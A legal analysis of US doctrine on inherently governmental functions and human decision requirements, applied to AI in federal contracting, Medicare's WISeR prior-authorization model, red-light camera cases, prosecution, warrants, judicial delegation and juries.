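The *Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998* defines a function as inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This includes work that requires discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government, such as decisions about money and entitlements. The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice.

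Congress passed the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 to open more government work to companies. Each agency must publish a yearly list of the activities its employees perform that are not inherently governmental, and must generally hold a competition if it considers contracting one out. The ban on contracting out inherently governmental work is in executive branch rules, not in the Act.

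OMB's Circular A-76 governs competitions between federal employees and companies for the same work. Its 2003 version reserved activities that require "substantial discretion," a slightly narrower category than the Act's. Congress later asked OMB for a single definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which kept the Act's definition and added two tests.

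Under the policy letter, contractors may not do work that by its nature exercises sovereign power, such as arresting people for the government or sentencing them to prison, no matter how detailed their instructions. Under a second test, which concerns discretion, contractors may not commit the government to one course of action over another unless existing guidance sets the range of acceptable choices and officials meaningfully oversee the work, giving final approval where necessary. Contractors may therefore use some judgment, but their work must not be so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it effectively preempts the officials' decision.

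The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, implements this policy for officials who buy services. It bans contracts for inherently governmental functions, lists 20 examples, and requires a written determination that a proposed service contract includes no such functions.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the FAR rewritten to keep only what statute or sound purchasing requires. The rewrite kept the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, told purchasing staff at the General Services Administration (GSA) that it had only made the ban's wording clearer. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that all 20 examples of such functions remained. The rewrite deleted the provisions on A-76 competitions because Congress has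 blocked them since 2008.

Agencies began using the new text before it became a formal regulation. The Defense Department did so in February 2026 under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would put the ban in the chapter on service contracts. The overhaul was still under way in October, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

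According to The Global Trade Law Journal (2026), a companion proposal would have the council periodically consider letting provisions expire if no statute or executive order requires them. The 1998 Act defines reserved work but does not forbid contracts for it, so the ban on such contracts could come up for review.

The policy letter describes some work as "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Agencies may contract out this work but must watch it more carefully. The FAR's examples include helping to develop regulations, evaluating another contractor's performance and giving officials legal advice. The difference between this work and work reserved for the government can be small. For example, a contractor may provide inspection services, but only the government may approve an inspection. The FAR Council's proposal would require enough qualified government employees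 to oversee such contractors, and clear labels on documents that contractors produce.

### Why the doctrine fits AI badly

Under the FAR, only government employees may draft replies to letters from Congress, so an agency may not hire a consultant to write them. But if an employee pastes a senator's letter into a commercial chatbot and sends the result, the employee has apparently drafted the reply, even though a company's product generated every sentence.

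The Federal Acquisition Regulation's ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions applies to contracts for services, so it does not cover software that an agency's own staff build and run, even if nobody reads the output. The definition in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 is stricter if read literally, because it requires performance by federal employees and a program is not an employee. But the Act uses the definition only to decide which activities agencies must list each year.

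With a few exceptions, a statute bars agencies from paying outside advisers to evaluate proposals for a new contract unless the agency head finds that qualified government staff are not readily available. The FAR Council's proposal generally excludes routine information technology services from its definition of advisory services. An AI subscription that summarizes bids may therefore fall outside a restriction that would apply to a consultant hired to write the same summaries.

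At least one agency has voluntarily applied to software a limit that the FAR places on contractors. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that AI might summarize their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command promised that government personnel would make every final judgment and that it would "not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool," but it did not promise that the evaluators would read the proposals.

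The employer test is still worthwhile because federal employees can rely on their oath and legal protection if they refuse an unlawful order, whereas a contractor's staff answer to a company that wants its contract renewed. But the doctrine was written when any work an agency did not contract out had to be done by an employee, which is no longer true.

### When a vendor's choices become the government's

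When an agency buys a decision-making service, the policy letter's discretion test is a reasonable guide. The test focuses on who set the range of acceptable results and whether officials see the choices the vendor makes within it. A vendor that picks the cutoff in a fraud-detection tool has set the range itself. If the agency picks the cutoff after testing several on old cases, the vendor is carrying out the agency's policy.

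The FAR reserves decisions about what the government should buy for government employees, but an agency may let a contractor buy supplies at prices within a specified range and subject to reasonable conditions. The same principle could apply to AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks through its own series of actions. A vendor's agent could reorder printer paper below a fixed price, but it would be doing reserved work if it decided whether the office needed a new records system.

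Updates are harder to classify because they may not be meant as policy. For example, a state transportation department might use a vendor's model to sort photographs of bridges into those that look sound and those that need an engineer's visit. If the model stopped flagging a certain kind of rust after an update, fewer bridges would get a visit, even though the department's written instructions had not changed. The department could keep control by testing each new version on old photographs before using it and by sending engineers to a random sample of the bridges the model passed. Without those checks, the model's classification of a bridge as sound would be final in practice.

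Recent federal guidance and proposals on buying AI help more in identifying whom the government can hold responsible when an AI supplier breaks the contract terms than in deciding which judgments an agent may make. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2025 memorandum, leaves more general federal policies in force, so the ban on contracting out reserved work still applies to AI purchases. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, a draft GSA contract clause would make the main contractor responsible for the compliance of its AI suppliers, even a platform company that has not signed the contract. GRSM's *July 2026 Government Contracts Legal Update and Podcast* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GSA proposed a separate data-safeguarding rule for contractors that provide language models.

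### Florida's red-light cameras

Two Florida cases tested how much a vendor may do before an officer makes the formal decision. State law lets cities enforce red lights by camera. A traffic enforcement officer must issue each citation, but an employee or agent of the city may review the images first.

The city of Hollywood hired American Traffic Solutions, an Arizona company whose staff reviewed the recordings and decided which ones to send to the city. An officer there clicked to accept or reject each one. If the officer accepted a recording, the company mailed a notice to the car's owner. If the owner did not pay, the company produced a citation with the officer's electronic signature and sent the data to the court.

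In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeals court held that the city had unlawfully delegated its police power to its red-light camera vendor. The city's officer never saw the recordings that the vendor discarded, so the vendor in effect chose whom the city could prosecute. The court also held that the city could not let the vendor issue citations, and it upheld the dismissal of Arem's ticket.

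The city of Aventura used the same company but gave it written guidelines for sorting the images and required it to send unclear cases to the police. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court allowed this arrangement and disapproved the reasoning in *Arem*. It held that a vendor may sort images under the city's written guidelines as long as a trained officer decides whether there is probable cause to issue a citation.

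The court was interpreting a state statute, but Aventura's system would also do fairly well under the federal discretion test, because the city set the criteria and its officers made the contested judgments. A current AI model could probably replace the company's reviewers without changing that result, since it can apply written guidelines to images. The city would have to decide how uncertain the model must be before it refers a recording to an officer, because that threshold determines which cases count as close.

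*Jimenez* is a weaker precedent for software that turns people down. A driver whose recording the vendor discards gets no ticket, and an officer looks at the images before any driver gets one. If a vendor's software rejects applications for a benefit and forwards only the promising ones, no official sees the applications of the people it harms.

Florida also removed an obvious temptation. Its statute bars cities from paying camera vendors according to the number of violations they detect.

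### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, gives its AI vendors a financial interest in the outcome. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

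A doctor or hospital can request approval before a treatment, or go ahead and face a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI and other tools to check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. A licensed clinician must make any decision to deny it.

The clinician works for the vendor, however, and the vendor earns a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for its performance. A clinician who often overrules the software in a patient's favor reduces the vendor's income. Medicare's rules limit the clinician's discretion, but they ultimately depend on whether care is "reasonable and necessary," which leaves room for judgment in difficult cases.

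A rule requiring a human decision can be very different from one requiring a decision by a government employee. The WISeR model requires a human decision on every refusal but assigns that decision to a company. If Medicare instead ran the reviews on its own software and sent refusals automatically, the ban on contracting out would not apply, and no person would need to decide on a refusal.

The doctrine does not forbid WISeR, even though the 1998 Act's examples of reserved work include judgments about entitlements. Congress can make exceptions to its own definition, and it made a very large one for Medicare, whose statutes have let private companies process and decide claims since the program began.

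Savings will be a poor measure of WISeR's success, because refusing necessary care also saves money. The share of refusals that reviewers later reverse would be more informative, though it would miss patients who gave up after the first refusal.

### Who can enforce the limits

Companies have the clearest way to enforce the doctrine. A company that hopes to win a contract can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or with the Court of Federal Claims, and argue that the contract includes work reserved for government employees. Bidders will seldom want to do this, because a successful protest may mean that nobody gets the contract. An existing contractor that is about to lose the work has more reason to protest.

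The 1998 Act also allows challenges to an agency's yearly list, but only from interested companies, their trade associations, federal employees whose office might compete for the work, and those employees' unions. People whose benefits or licenses depend on the work cannot file one. Challengers have 30 days to object, and the agency head decides any appeal.

GAO and the agencies' inspectors general can audit a contract without waiting for a complaint, but they can only recommend changes. OMB officials can overrule an agency's judgment about whether a function is inherently governmental, but that power helps little if the White House wants the work automated.

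Congress can also attach conditions, known as riders, to the laws that fund agencies. One rider bars agencies from holding A-76 competitions to move federal jobs to contractors, but an agency that buys software and leaves vacancies unfilled has not held one. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny funds for WISeR, but the model started anyway.

The doctrine is of little help in court to a person harmed by a vendor's decision. The 2011 policy letter states that it creates no enforceable rights. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if a court found a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. Arem succeeded because he was defending himself against a ticket, and Florida's statute specified who had to issue it. A person facing a federal agency would usually do better to argue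 that the agency unlawfully subdelegated its power, or failed to supervise a private body as the private nondelegation doctrine requires.

Even raising that argument is expensive under WISeR, because a patient cannot formally appeal a refusal of advance approval. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, or provide the treatment and appeal once Medicare denies the claim, but by then someone has to pay for the treatment.

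## Human judgment by prosecutors, magistrates and judges

In the Florida camera cases, an officer had to find probable cause before a driver received a ticket. A serious criminal case requires similar decisions from several people. A prosecutor decides whether to bring a charge, a magistrate usually has to approve a search of someone's home, and a judge presides over the trial and normally sets the sentence. All of them can refuse, but the law protects some refusals more than others. Courts seldom check how much thought went into a decision to proceed.

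### The decision to charge

American prosecutors may decline to charge someone despite overwhelming evidence, for example because they think the crime trivial or want to spend the office's time on a more serious one. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) the Supreme Court said that if a prosecutor has probable cause, the choice of whether to prosecute and for what generally rests "entirely in his discretion." Courts will intervene if a prosecutor picks defendants by race or religion, but a defendant must show this with clear evidence, because the presumption of regularity applies to prosecutors too.

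The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure require "an attorney for the government" to sign every indictment, the formal accusation approved by a grand jury. In 1964 a federal judge in Mississippi ordered the local US attorney, Robert Hauberg, to sign perjury indictments against two Black men who had testified in a voting-rights case. Hauberg refused, on instructions from the acting Attorney General, and the judge held him in contempt. In *United States v. Cox* (1965) a divided appeals court reversed the order. It held that the indictments were not valid without the signature and that no judge could compel a prosecutor to sign.

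A model could read a police file, choose a charge and draft the indictment, and a lawyer could then sign it without opening the file. The signature requirement would still give that lawyer a veto. A decision not to charge needs no signature, so the federal rules on indictments would not stop a prosecutor's office from letting software discard cases in bulk, much as Hollywood's camera vendor discarded recordings.

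The courts also limit who may prosecute on the government's behalf. Louis Vuitton had obtained a court order against people accused of selling fake handbags. When the company suspected them of breaking the order, a judge appointed its lawyers to prosecute them for criminal contempt. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions in *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987). It held that a court may appoint a private lawyer to prosecute contempt, but not one who represents a party that benefits from the order. The same objection would apply to a vendor whose software chose defendants and whose fee rose with convictions.

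### The indictments of James Comey and Letitia James

The most important recent case on who may bring a charge did not involve AI. By September 2025, President Trump wanted charges against James Comey, the FBI director he had dismissed in 2017, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. Sources told ABC News (2026) that Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney for eastern Virginia, had resisted bringing them. Trump forced Siebert out, and Attorney General Pam Bondi replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never been a prosecutor.

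Within days, Halligan obtained an indictment charging Comey with making false statements to Congress and obstructing a congressional proceeding. Two weeks later she obtained one charging James with bank fraud and making false statements to a lender. In each case she was the only prosecutor to appear before the grand jury and the only one to sign the indictment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed*.

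Judge Cameron Currie of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the cases against Comey and James on November 24, 2025, in *United States v. Comey* and a parallel ruling. A federal statute lets the Attorney General fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days, after which the power to make an interim appointment passes to the local federal judges. Interim US Attorney Siebert's 120 days had run out in May, so Attorney General Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan in September. Currie held that Halligan's acts, including presenting and signing the indictments, were therefore unlawful exercises of executive power.

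Bondi had tried to fix the problem on October 31 by ratifying Halligan's work, after what she said was a review of the grand jury proceedings. Currie rejected this. If it were enough, she wrote, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" into the grand jury room and have the Attorney General approve afterwards, the ABA Journal reported. By the same reasoning, an agency that let a program do a prosecutor's work before the grand jury could not count on later approval to make it lawful.

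The dismissals formally left the government free to charge both people again. But the time limit on Comey's charges had expired, and Currie suggested in a footnote that a void indictment does not pause the limit, as Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan's Invalid Appointment* explains. Grand juries twice declined to indict James again, and Halligan left the post in January 2026.

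On appeal, Bondi called the problem at most a "paperwork mistake" that had harmed neither defendant, according to Burnson (2026), *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*. She also argued that independent grand jurors, not Halligan, had brought the charges. That argument makes the prosecutor sound like a messenger, which is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, heard the case on September 15, 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the invalid appointment doomed the indictments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

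Other courts have found that the administration kept US attorneys in place unlawfully but have not always dismissed their cases. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the disqualification of Sigal Chattah in Nevada (Sutherland, 2026, *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*). The trial judge let the indictments stand. Halligan's cases were unusually vulnerable to dismissal because no properly appointed prosecutor had taken part.

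The government has asked the Supreme Court to hear the Nevada case and a similar one from New York. The justices were due to discuss both on December 4, according to *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026). The New York petition, *United States v. Office of the New York State Attorney General* (Sauer, Duva and colleagues), also raises the question of whether someone who is not the lawful acting officer may still be given every duty of a vacant office that the law allows others to perform. A ruling that this is allowed would make it much easier to run an office without filling it.

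Siebert's reluctance did not stop the charges, since the President could replace him within days. The charges failed because Halligan's appointment broke the rules and no validly appointed prosecutor had joined her. If one career prosecutor had agreed to co-sign, the indictments would probably have survived. A lawyer acting alone can also do far more once software can sort the evidence, draft the charges and prepare questions for witnesses, so colleagues' reluctance will hold back fewer cases than it used to.

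Career prosecutors have some protection against dismissal. Maurene Comey prosecuted cases in Manhattan for nearly ten years until the Justice Department fired her by email in July 2025. By statute, the government may remove prosecutors like her only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service," and only after notice and a chance to respond. The government argued that these limits unconstitutionally restrict the President's power over the executive branch. Furman (2026) took up that question in October in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, and CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he ruled the firing unlawful. Comey was not fired for refusing an order, but a prosecutor who was would rely on the same statute.

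### Whether software could issue a warrant

The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a warrant but does not specify who must find it. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must make that judgment, rather than an officer involved in pursuing criminals. A magistrate here means any official with power to issue warrants.

Most of the later cases concern magistrates who were too close to the police. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general had taken charge of a murder investigation and then, as a justice of the peace, issued the warrant to search the suspect's car. The Court held the warrant invalid. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice signed an open-ended warrant for an adult bookstore, went along on the search, and spent hours looking at films and magazines and deciding which ones the police could seize. The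 Court said he had become a member, if not the leader, of the search party. A magistrate's pay can also compromise his neutrality. Georgia paid its justices of the peace five dollars for each warrant they issued and nothing for those they refused, until the Court ended the practice in 1977.

*Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972) is the strongest precedent for allowing software to issue warrants. Tampa let court clerks who were not lawyers issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The Court approved because a magistrate need only be neutral and detached, and capable of deciding whether probable cause exists. Both tests concern function. Probable cause is a practical judgment about likelihood, and a current language model could plausibly make it from an officer's sworn statement as well as a municipal clerk could. A court-run program with no stake in the result might be more detached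 than a magistrate who sees the same detectives every week.

Human review also sets a low standard for automated review to beat. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined more than 33,000 reviews in Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges approved over 93 percent of applications on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Like the FCC's low rejection rate in *Consumers' Research*, these figures do not prove carelessness.

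The first argument against software comes from *Shadwick* itself. The Tampa clerks worked for a court under a judge's supervision, and the Supreme Court left open whether a state could give the power to someone outside the judicial branch. It also associated the word "magistrate" with public civil officers. Federal law requires magistrate judges to have been members of the bar for at least five years, so Congress would have to change the statute before a program could do the job. In practice, police could also run a draft application through a copy of the same model and reword it until it passed. Officers can resubmit applications to a human too, but far fewer times.

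A court could hold that the Fourth Amendment presupposes a human official. But under *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors may usually use evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a defective warrant. The exceptions include cases in which the magistrate "wholly abandoned his judicial role," which might describe a judge who forwarded a program's answer without reading it.

### Police reports and Virginia's rule

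Magistrates and prosecutors rely on written police accounts, and software increasingly writes them. Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon introduced in 2024, produces a report from the audio of an encounter. Utah and California responded in 2025 with signature rules. Utah requires any report written with generative AI to carry a notice and the officer's certification that they have read and checked it. California requires the officer to sign a statement that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it used.

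Requiring only a certification encourages officers to sign reports in bulk, as bank employees did with foreclosure papers. California's rule on drafts matters more, because a defense lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see what, if anything, the officer corrected. The drafts do need checking. Police in Heber City, Utah, found that software they were trying out had reported an officer turning into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An invented admission, or a wrong account of who spoke first, would be easier to overlook.

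Virginia went further in 2025. The Code of Virginia's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) requires the judicial officer or other person charged with a decision to make it, and bars any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker." The section applies to pretrial detention, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation and parole, so unlike the federal signature rule, it also covers a decision to drop a case. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025).

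Virginia's law may still let officials defer entirely to AI recommendations. The version that first passed the House, as summarized in the Virginia Public Access Project's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool for criminal justice purpose* (2025), barred officials from using an AI recommendation as the "sole basis" for a decision. The enacted version has no such limit, and a parole official who always follows the software's score is still a human making the decision. Under the section, AI recommendations remain open to any challenge the law already permits, but it sets no penalty and does not define "involvement."

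### What federal judges may hand to others

Article III of the Constitution gives the federal judicial power to judges who serve for life, barring misconduct, and whose pay Congress cannot cut. Those protections let judges rule against the government without risking their jobs. Yet these judges pass much of their work to magistrate judges, whom they appoint to eight-year terms.

The Supreme Court has allowed federal judges to delegate work to magistrates on the grounds that the judge keeps control of the decision or that the parties consent. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a magistrate heard testimony about whether a defendant's statements to federal agents were voluntary, and disbelieved the defendant. The district judge adopted that finding without hearing the witnesses. The Court upheld the conviction because the judge could reject the recommendation or hear the witnesses again,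 so that "the ultimate decision is made by the district court." A magistrate judge may preside over jury selection in a felony trial only if the parties consent, a practice the Court allowed in 1991.

The judge's duty to reexamine a magistrate judge's recommendation mostly depends on an objection. If neither side objects, the judge may adopt the recommendation without examining it, as the Court accepted in *Thomas v. Arn* (1985). Congress could perhaps put software in the magistrate judge's place under the same terms. But the Court relied on the fact that judges choose and supervise their magistrates, and a court would have much less control over a model rented from a vendor.

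No statute governs how much a judge's law clerks may write, and clerks commonly draft opinions. Judges sometimes sign drafts written by the winning side's lawyers. The Supreme Court criticized that practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), but held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the court's own. An opinion drafted by an AI model and signed by a judge would presumably be treated the same way.

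A federal court cannot count the vote of a judge who dies before its decision is released. Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the Ninth Circuit wrote the opinion in a dispute over whether employers could use past salaries to justify paying women less. He died on March 29, 2018, and the court published the opinion eleven days later. It counted his vote, which made the majority, explaining that the judges had finished voting before he died. In *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019), the Supreme Court threw out the decision. It reasoned that federal judges serve "for life, not for eternity," and that judges may change their minds until a decision is released, which a dead judge cannot do.

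Nobody doubted how Reinhardt would have voted, but as in *Giordano*, correctly predicting an official's decision could not substitute for the official making it. For the same reason, a model trained on a judge's opinions could not vote in the judge's place.

### Court orders drafted with AI

Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers noticed serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had paused a state law against diversity programs in an order that named parties who were not in the lawsuit. Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges for an explanation. Neals answered that an intern had used ChatGPT for research. Wingate answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity,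 an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Each said his ruling had gone out before the usual checks.

The errors reached the public because the other side's lawyers read the orders closely. A person without a lawyer might not have caught them.

On July 31, 2025, the federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases. Users are advised to verify AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. The guidance leaves each court to write its own policy. It is advisory and gives losing parties no new right to find out whether AI wrote a ruling.

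### Court rules in France and China

France restricted automated judging in January 1978, long before it was practical. Its data protection law provided that no court decision involving an assessment of human behavior could be based on automated processing that profiles the person's personality. The law was less strict with government offices and companies, which only had to avoid using such a profile as the *sole* basis for a decision. Under the French wording, a judge may not rely on a defendant's risk score even as one factor among many, whereas judges in several American states routinely consult such scores. The ban covers only profiles of people, so a judge could still use a model to research the law or draft a ruling on a contract.

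In 2019 France also made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyze or predict how they decide. That would hinder anyone trying to build a model of a particular judge.

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that encourages courts to use AI widely but bars it from deciding cases in place of judges, whatever the level of the technology. AI output is for reference only, judges remain responsible for the judgment, and they may stop using the software at any time. Judges may have less freedom in practice. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported an official's account of a system that judges had to consult on every case, and they had to explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The extra work gives judges with heavy caseloads a reason to accept the recommendation, and a superior could count the rejections.

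### Whether software should judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Volokh argues that people should assess an AI judge by its work. He proposes a contest in which a program and several human lawyers write opinions in the same cases, and experts who do not know which is which rate how persuasive the opinions are. If the program does at least as well as the average human, he considers it good enough for the job. He thinks it does not matter whether the program understands anything, just as a patient cares more about an accurate diagnosis than about how the doctor reached it. Courts would begin by using programs as law clerks and give them larger roles as trust grew.

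The test usefully compares software with real judges instead of ideal ones, but it can reward persuasive writing that supports a wrong result. A model trained to please readers may be especially good at justifying whichever result it reaches. Expert raters may not notice when that result is wrong, since in hard cases a competent lawyer can write a convincing opinion for either party.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and largely ignored precedent. The model followed precedent and largely ignored sympathy, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked,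 and they called it a "formalist judge."

That result supports both sides. People who want like cases treated alike will prefer the model, because a war crimes defendant's personal appeal has no bearing on whether the lower court followed the law. Others will answer that judges use sympathy to soften rules that work badly in a particular case, and that a judge who never departs from the rules is dangerous when the law is unjust. One simulated appeal with 31 judges cannot settle whether the judges were softening a bad rule or just favoring a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. In a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law applied to an accident. The model reached the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so only about half the time.

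In his annual report for 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts argued for human trial judges. He wrote that a judge weighs whether a defendant's remorse is sincere, and that much can turn on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice." But psychologists have found that people are poor at detecting lies from demeanor, and appeal judges work almost entirely from written records. His argument applies better to sentencing than to interpreting a tax statute. Another argument for human judges, that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, concerns the legitimacy of a ruling more than its accuracy.

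Gaming is a harder problem for an AI judge than sympathy, because a litigant with access to the same model could test a thousand versions of a brief and file the one that won most often. Wealthy parties already research their judges, but they cannot test briefs on them before filing. Disagreement between two human judges also gives an appeals court a reason to look again, which it would lose if all courts used one model.

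None of these experiments measured independence. A federal judge who rules against the President keeps the job and the salary. For a model to have comparable protection, a law would have to settle who chooses it, who may retrain it and whether anyone may replace it after an unpopular ruling. Otherwise the office that ran the system could change how the model rules by updating it.

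## Juries and grand juries

Federal judges can rule against the government because their posts are secure, and jurors can because they have no post to lose. A court summons jurors from the local community for temporary service, and the President can neither choose nor dismiss them. The Constitution itself gives them the decision, which makes the jury the clearest requirement in American law that humans decide.

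The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from trying anyone for a serious crime without an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 people who hear the prosecutor's evidence in secret. At least 12 must find probable cause to indict. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused a trial by an "impartial jury," which can convict only if it finds guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The Seventh preserves juries in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars, which mostly means claims for money of a kind that English juries once decided.

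The federal juror qualification statute, which FindLaw reproduces, limits jury service to citizens aged 18 or over who have lived in the court's district for a year, know English, and have no mental or physical infirmity that would prevent satisfactory service. A current language model would meet only the English requirement. The rules also exempt active members of the armed forces, professional police and firefighters, and full-time public officers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands' *Juror Qualifications*, so these groups generally do not serve on juries.

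Congress could rewrite that statute, but it could not change what "jury" means in the Constitution. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court let states use six jurors instead of twelve, calling the traditional number a historical accident. The Court considered a jury's essential feature to be the "commonsense judgment of a group of laymen" placed between the accused and the accuser.

### Acquittal without reasons

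In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead over a sermon in the street. The judges fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and a higher court freed him. Jurors have since been safe from punishment for their verdicts.

American jurors in criminal cases normally announce only a verdict. With narrow exceptions, such as clear evidence of racial bias, the federal rules of evidence bar them from testifying about their deliberations. A judge may set aside a conviction for lack of evidence but may not convict someone the jury has acquitted, and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Jurors can therefore acquit a plainly guilty person because they think the law or the prosecution is unjust, although judges need not tell them they can. White juries in the South used the same power to acquit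 white men who had murdered Black people.

The law protects jurors' judgment without checking its quality. A juror might sleep through the evidence or go along with the most forceful member of the jury. A juror who asked a chatbot about the case would break the usual instruction against outside research, but a judge could hear evidence about it only if someone found out.

### Facts that only a jury may find

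Since 2000 the Supreme Court has expanded the list of facts that judges may not decide themselves. Charles Apprendi fired shots into a Black family's home and pleaded guilty to a weapons offense with a ten-year maximum. The judge found that he had acted from racial bias and sentenced him to 12 years. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Court held that a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. Judges may still find facts that affect a sentence below the maximum, and they may use software to do so.

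In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which concerned a murder conviction by ten votes to two, the Court held that state juries, like federal ones, must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. An earlier plurality of justices had asked whether unanimity served a useful purpose in a modern trial, but the *Ramos* majority refused to weigh the right by its usefulness. Anyone proposing to replace jurors with software would be making the same kind of argument, that something else does the job as well.

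*Erlinger v. United States* (2024) concerned a 15-year minimum sentence for gun possession by people with three earlier violent felonies committed on different occasions. The judge had decided that Paul Erlinger's old burglaries happened on separate occasions. The Court held that a unanimous jury had to decide that question, even if the answer seemed obvious to a judge.

Under a 2006 ruling, an appeals court may let a sentence stand despite a breach of these rules if it is sure that a jury would have found the missing fact. In *Giordano*, by contrast, a correct prediction that the authorized official would have approved the wiretap did not make it lawful.

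### Fines issued by agencies

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the Seventh Amendment to agency fines. The SEC had ordered George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he had a right to a jury, mainly because civil penalties are meant to punish, and courts of law traditionally handled punishment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might threaten more than 200 statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

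The Supreme Court drew a limit two years later in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The FCC had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. Eight justices upheld the FCC's penalty procedure because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. Unlike the SEC, which could take its fines out of a person's wages, the FCC can only ask the Justice Department to sue. The department must then prove the whole case from scratch, so that "the jury gets the last word." At least eleven other federal statutes set up similar procedures.

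The Seventh Amendment would apparently allow an agency with this kind of power to let software write every penalty order, because a recipient who refused to pay would keep the right to a jury. But AT&T and Verizon, despite having excellent lawyers, both paid before they challenged the orders, and a small business that received an official demand would be even more likely to pay. The Court saw no unlawful pressure in this, noting that criminal defendants may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence.

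### Cases that never reach a jury

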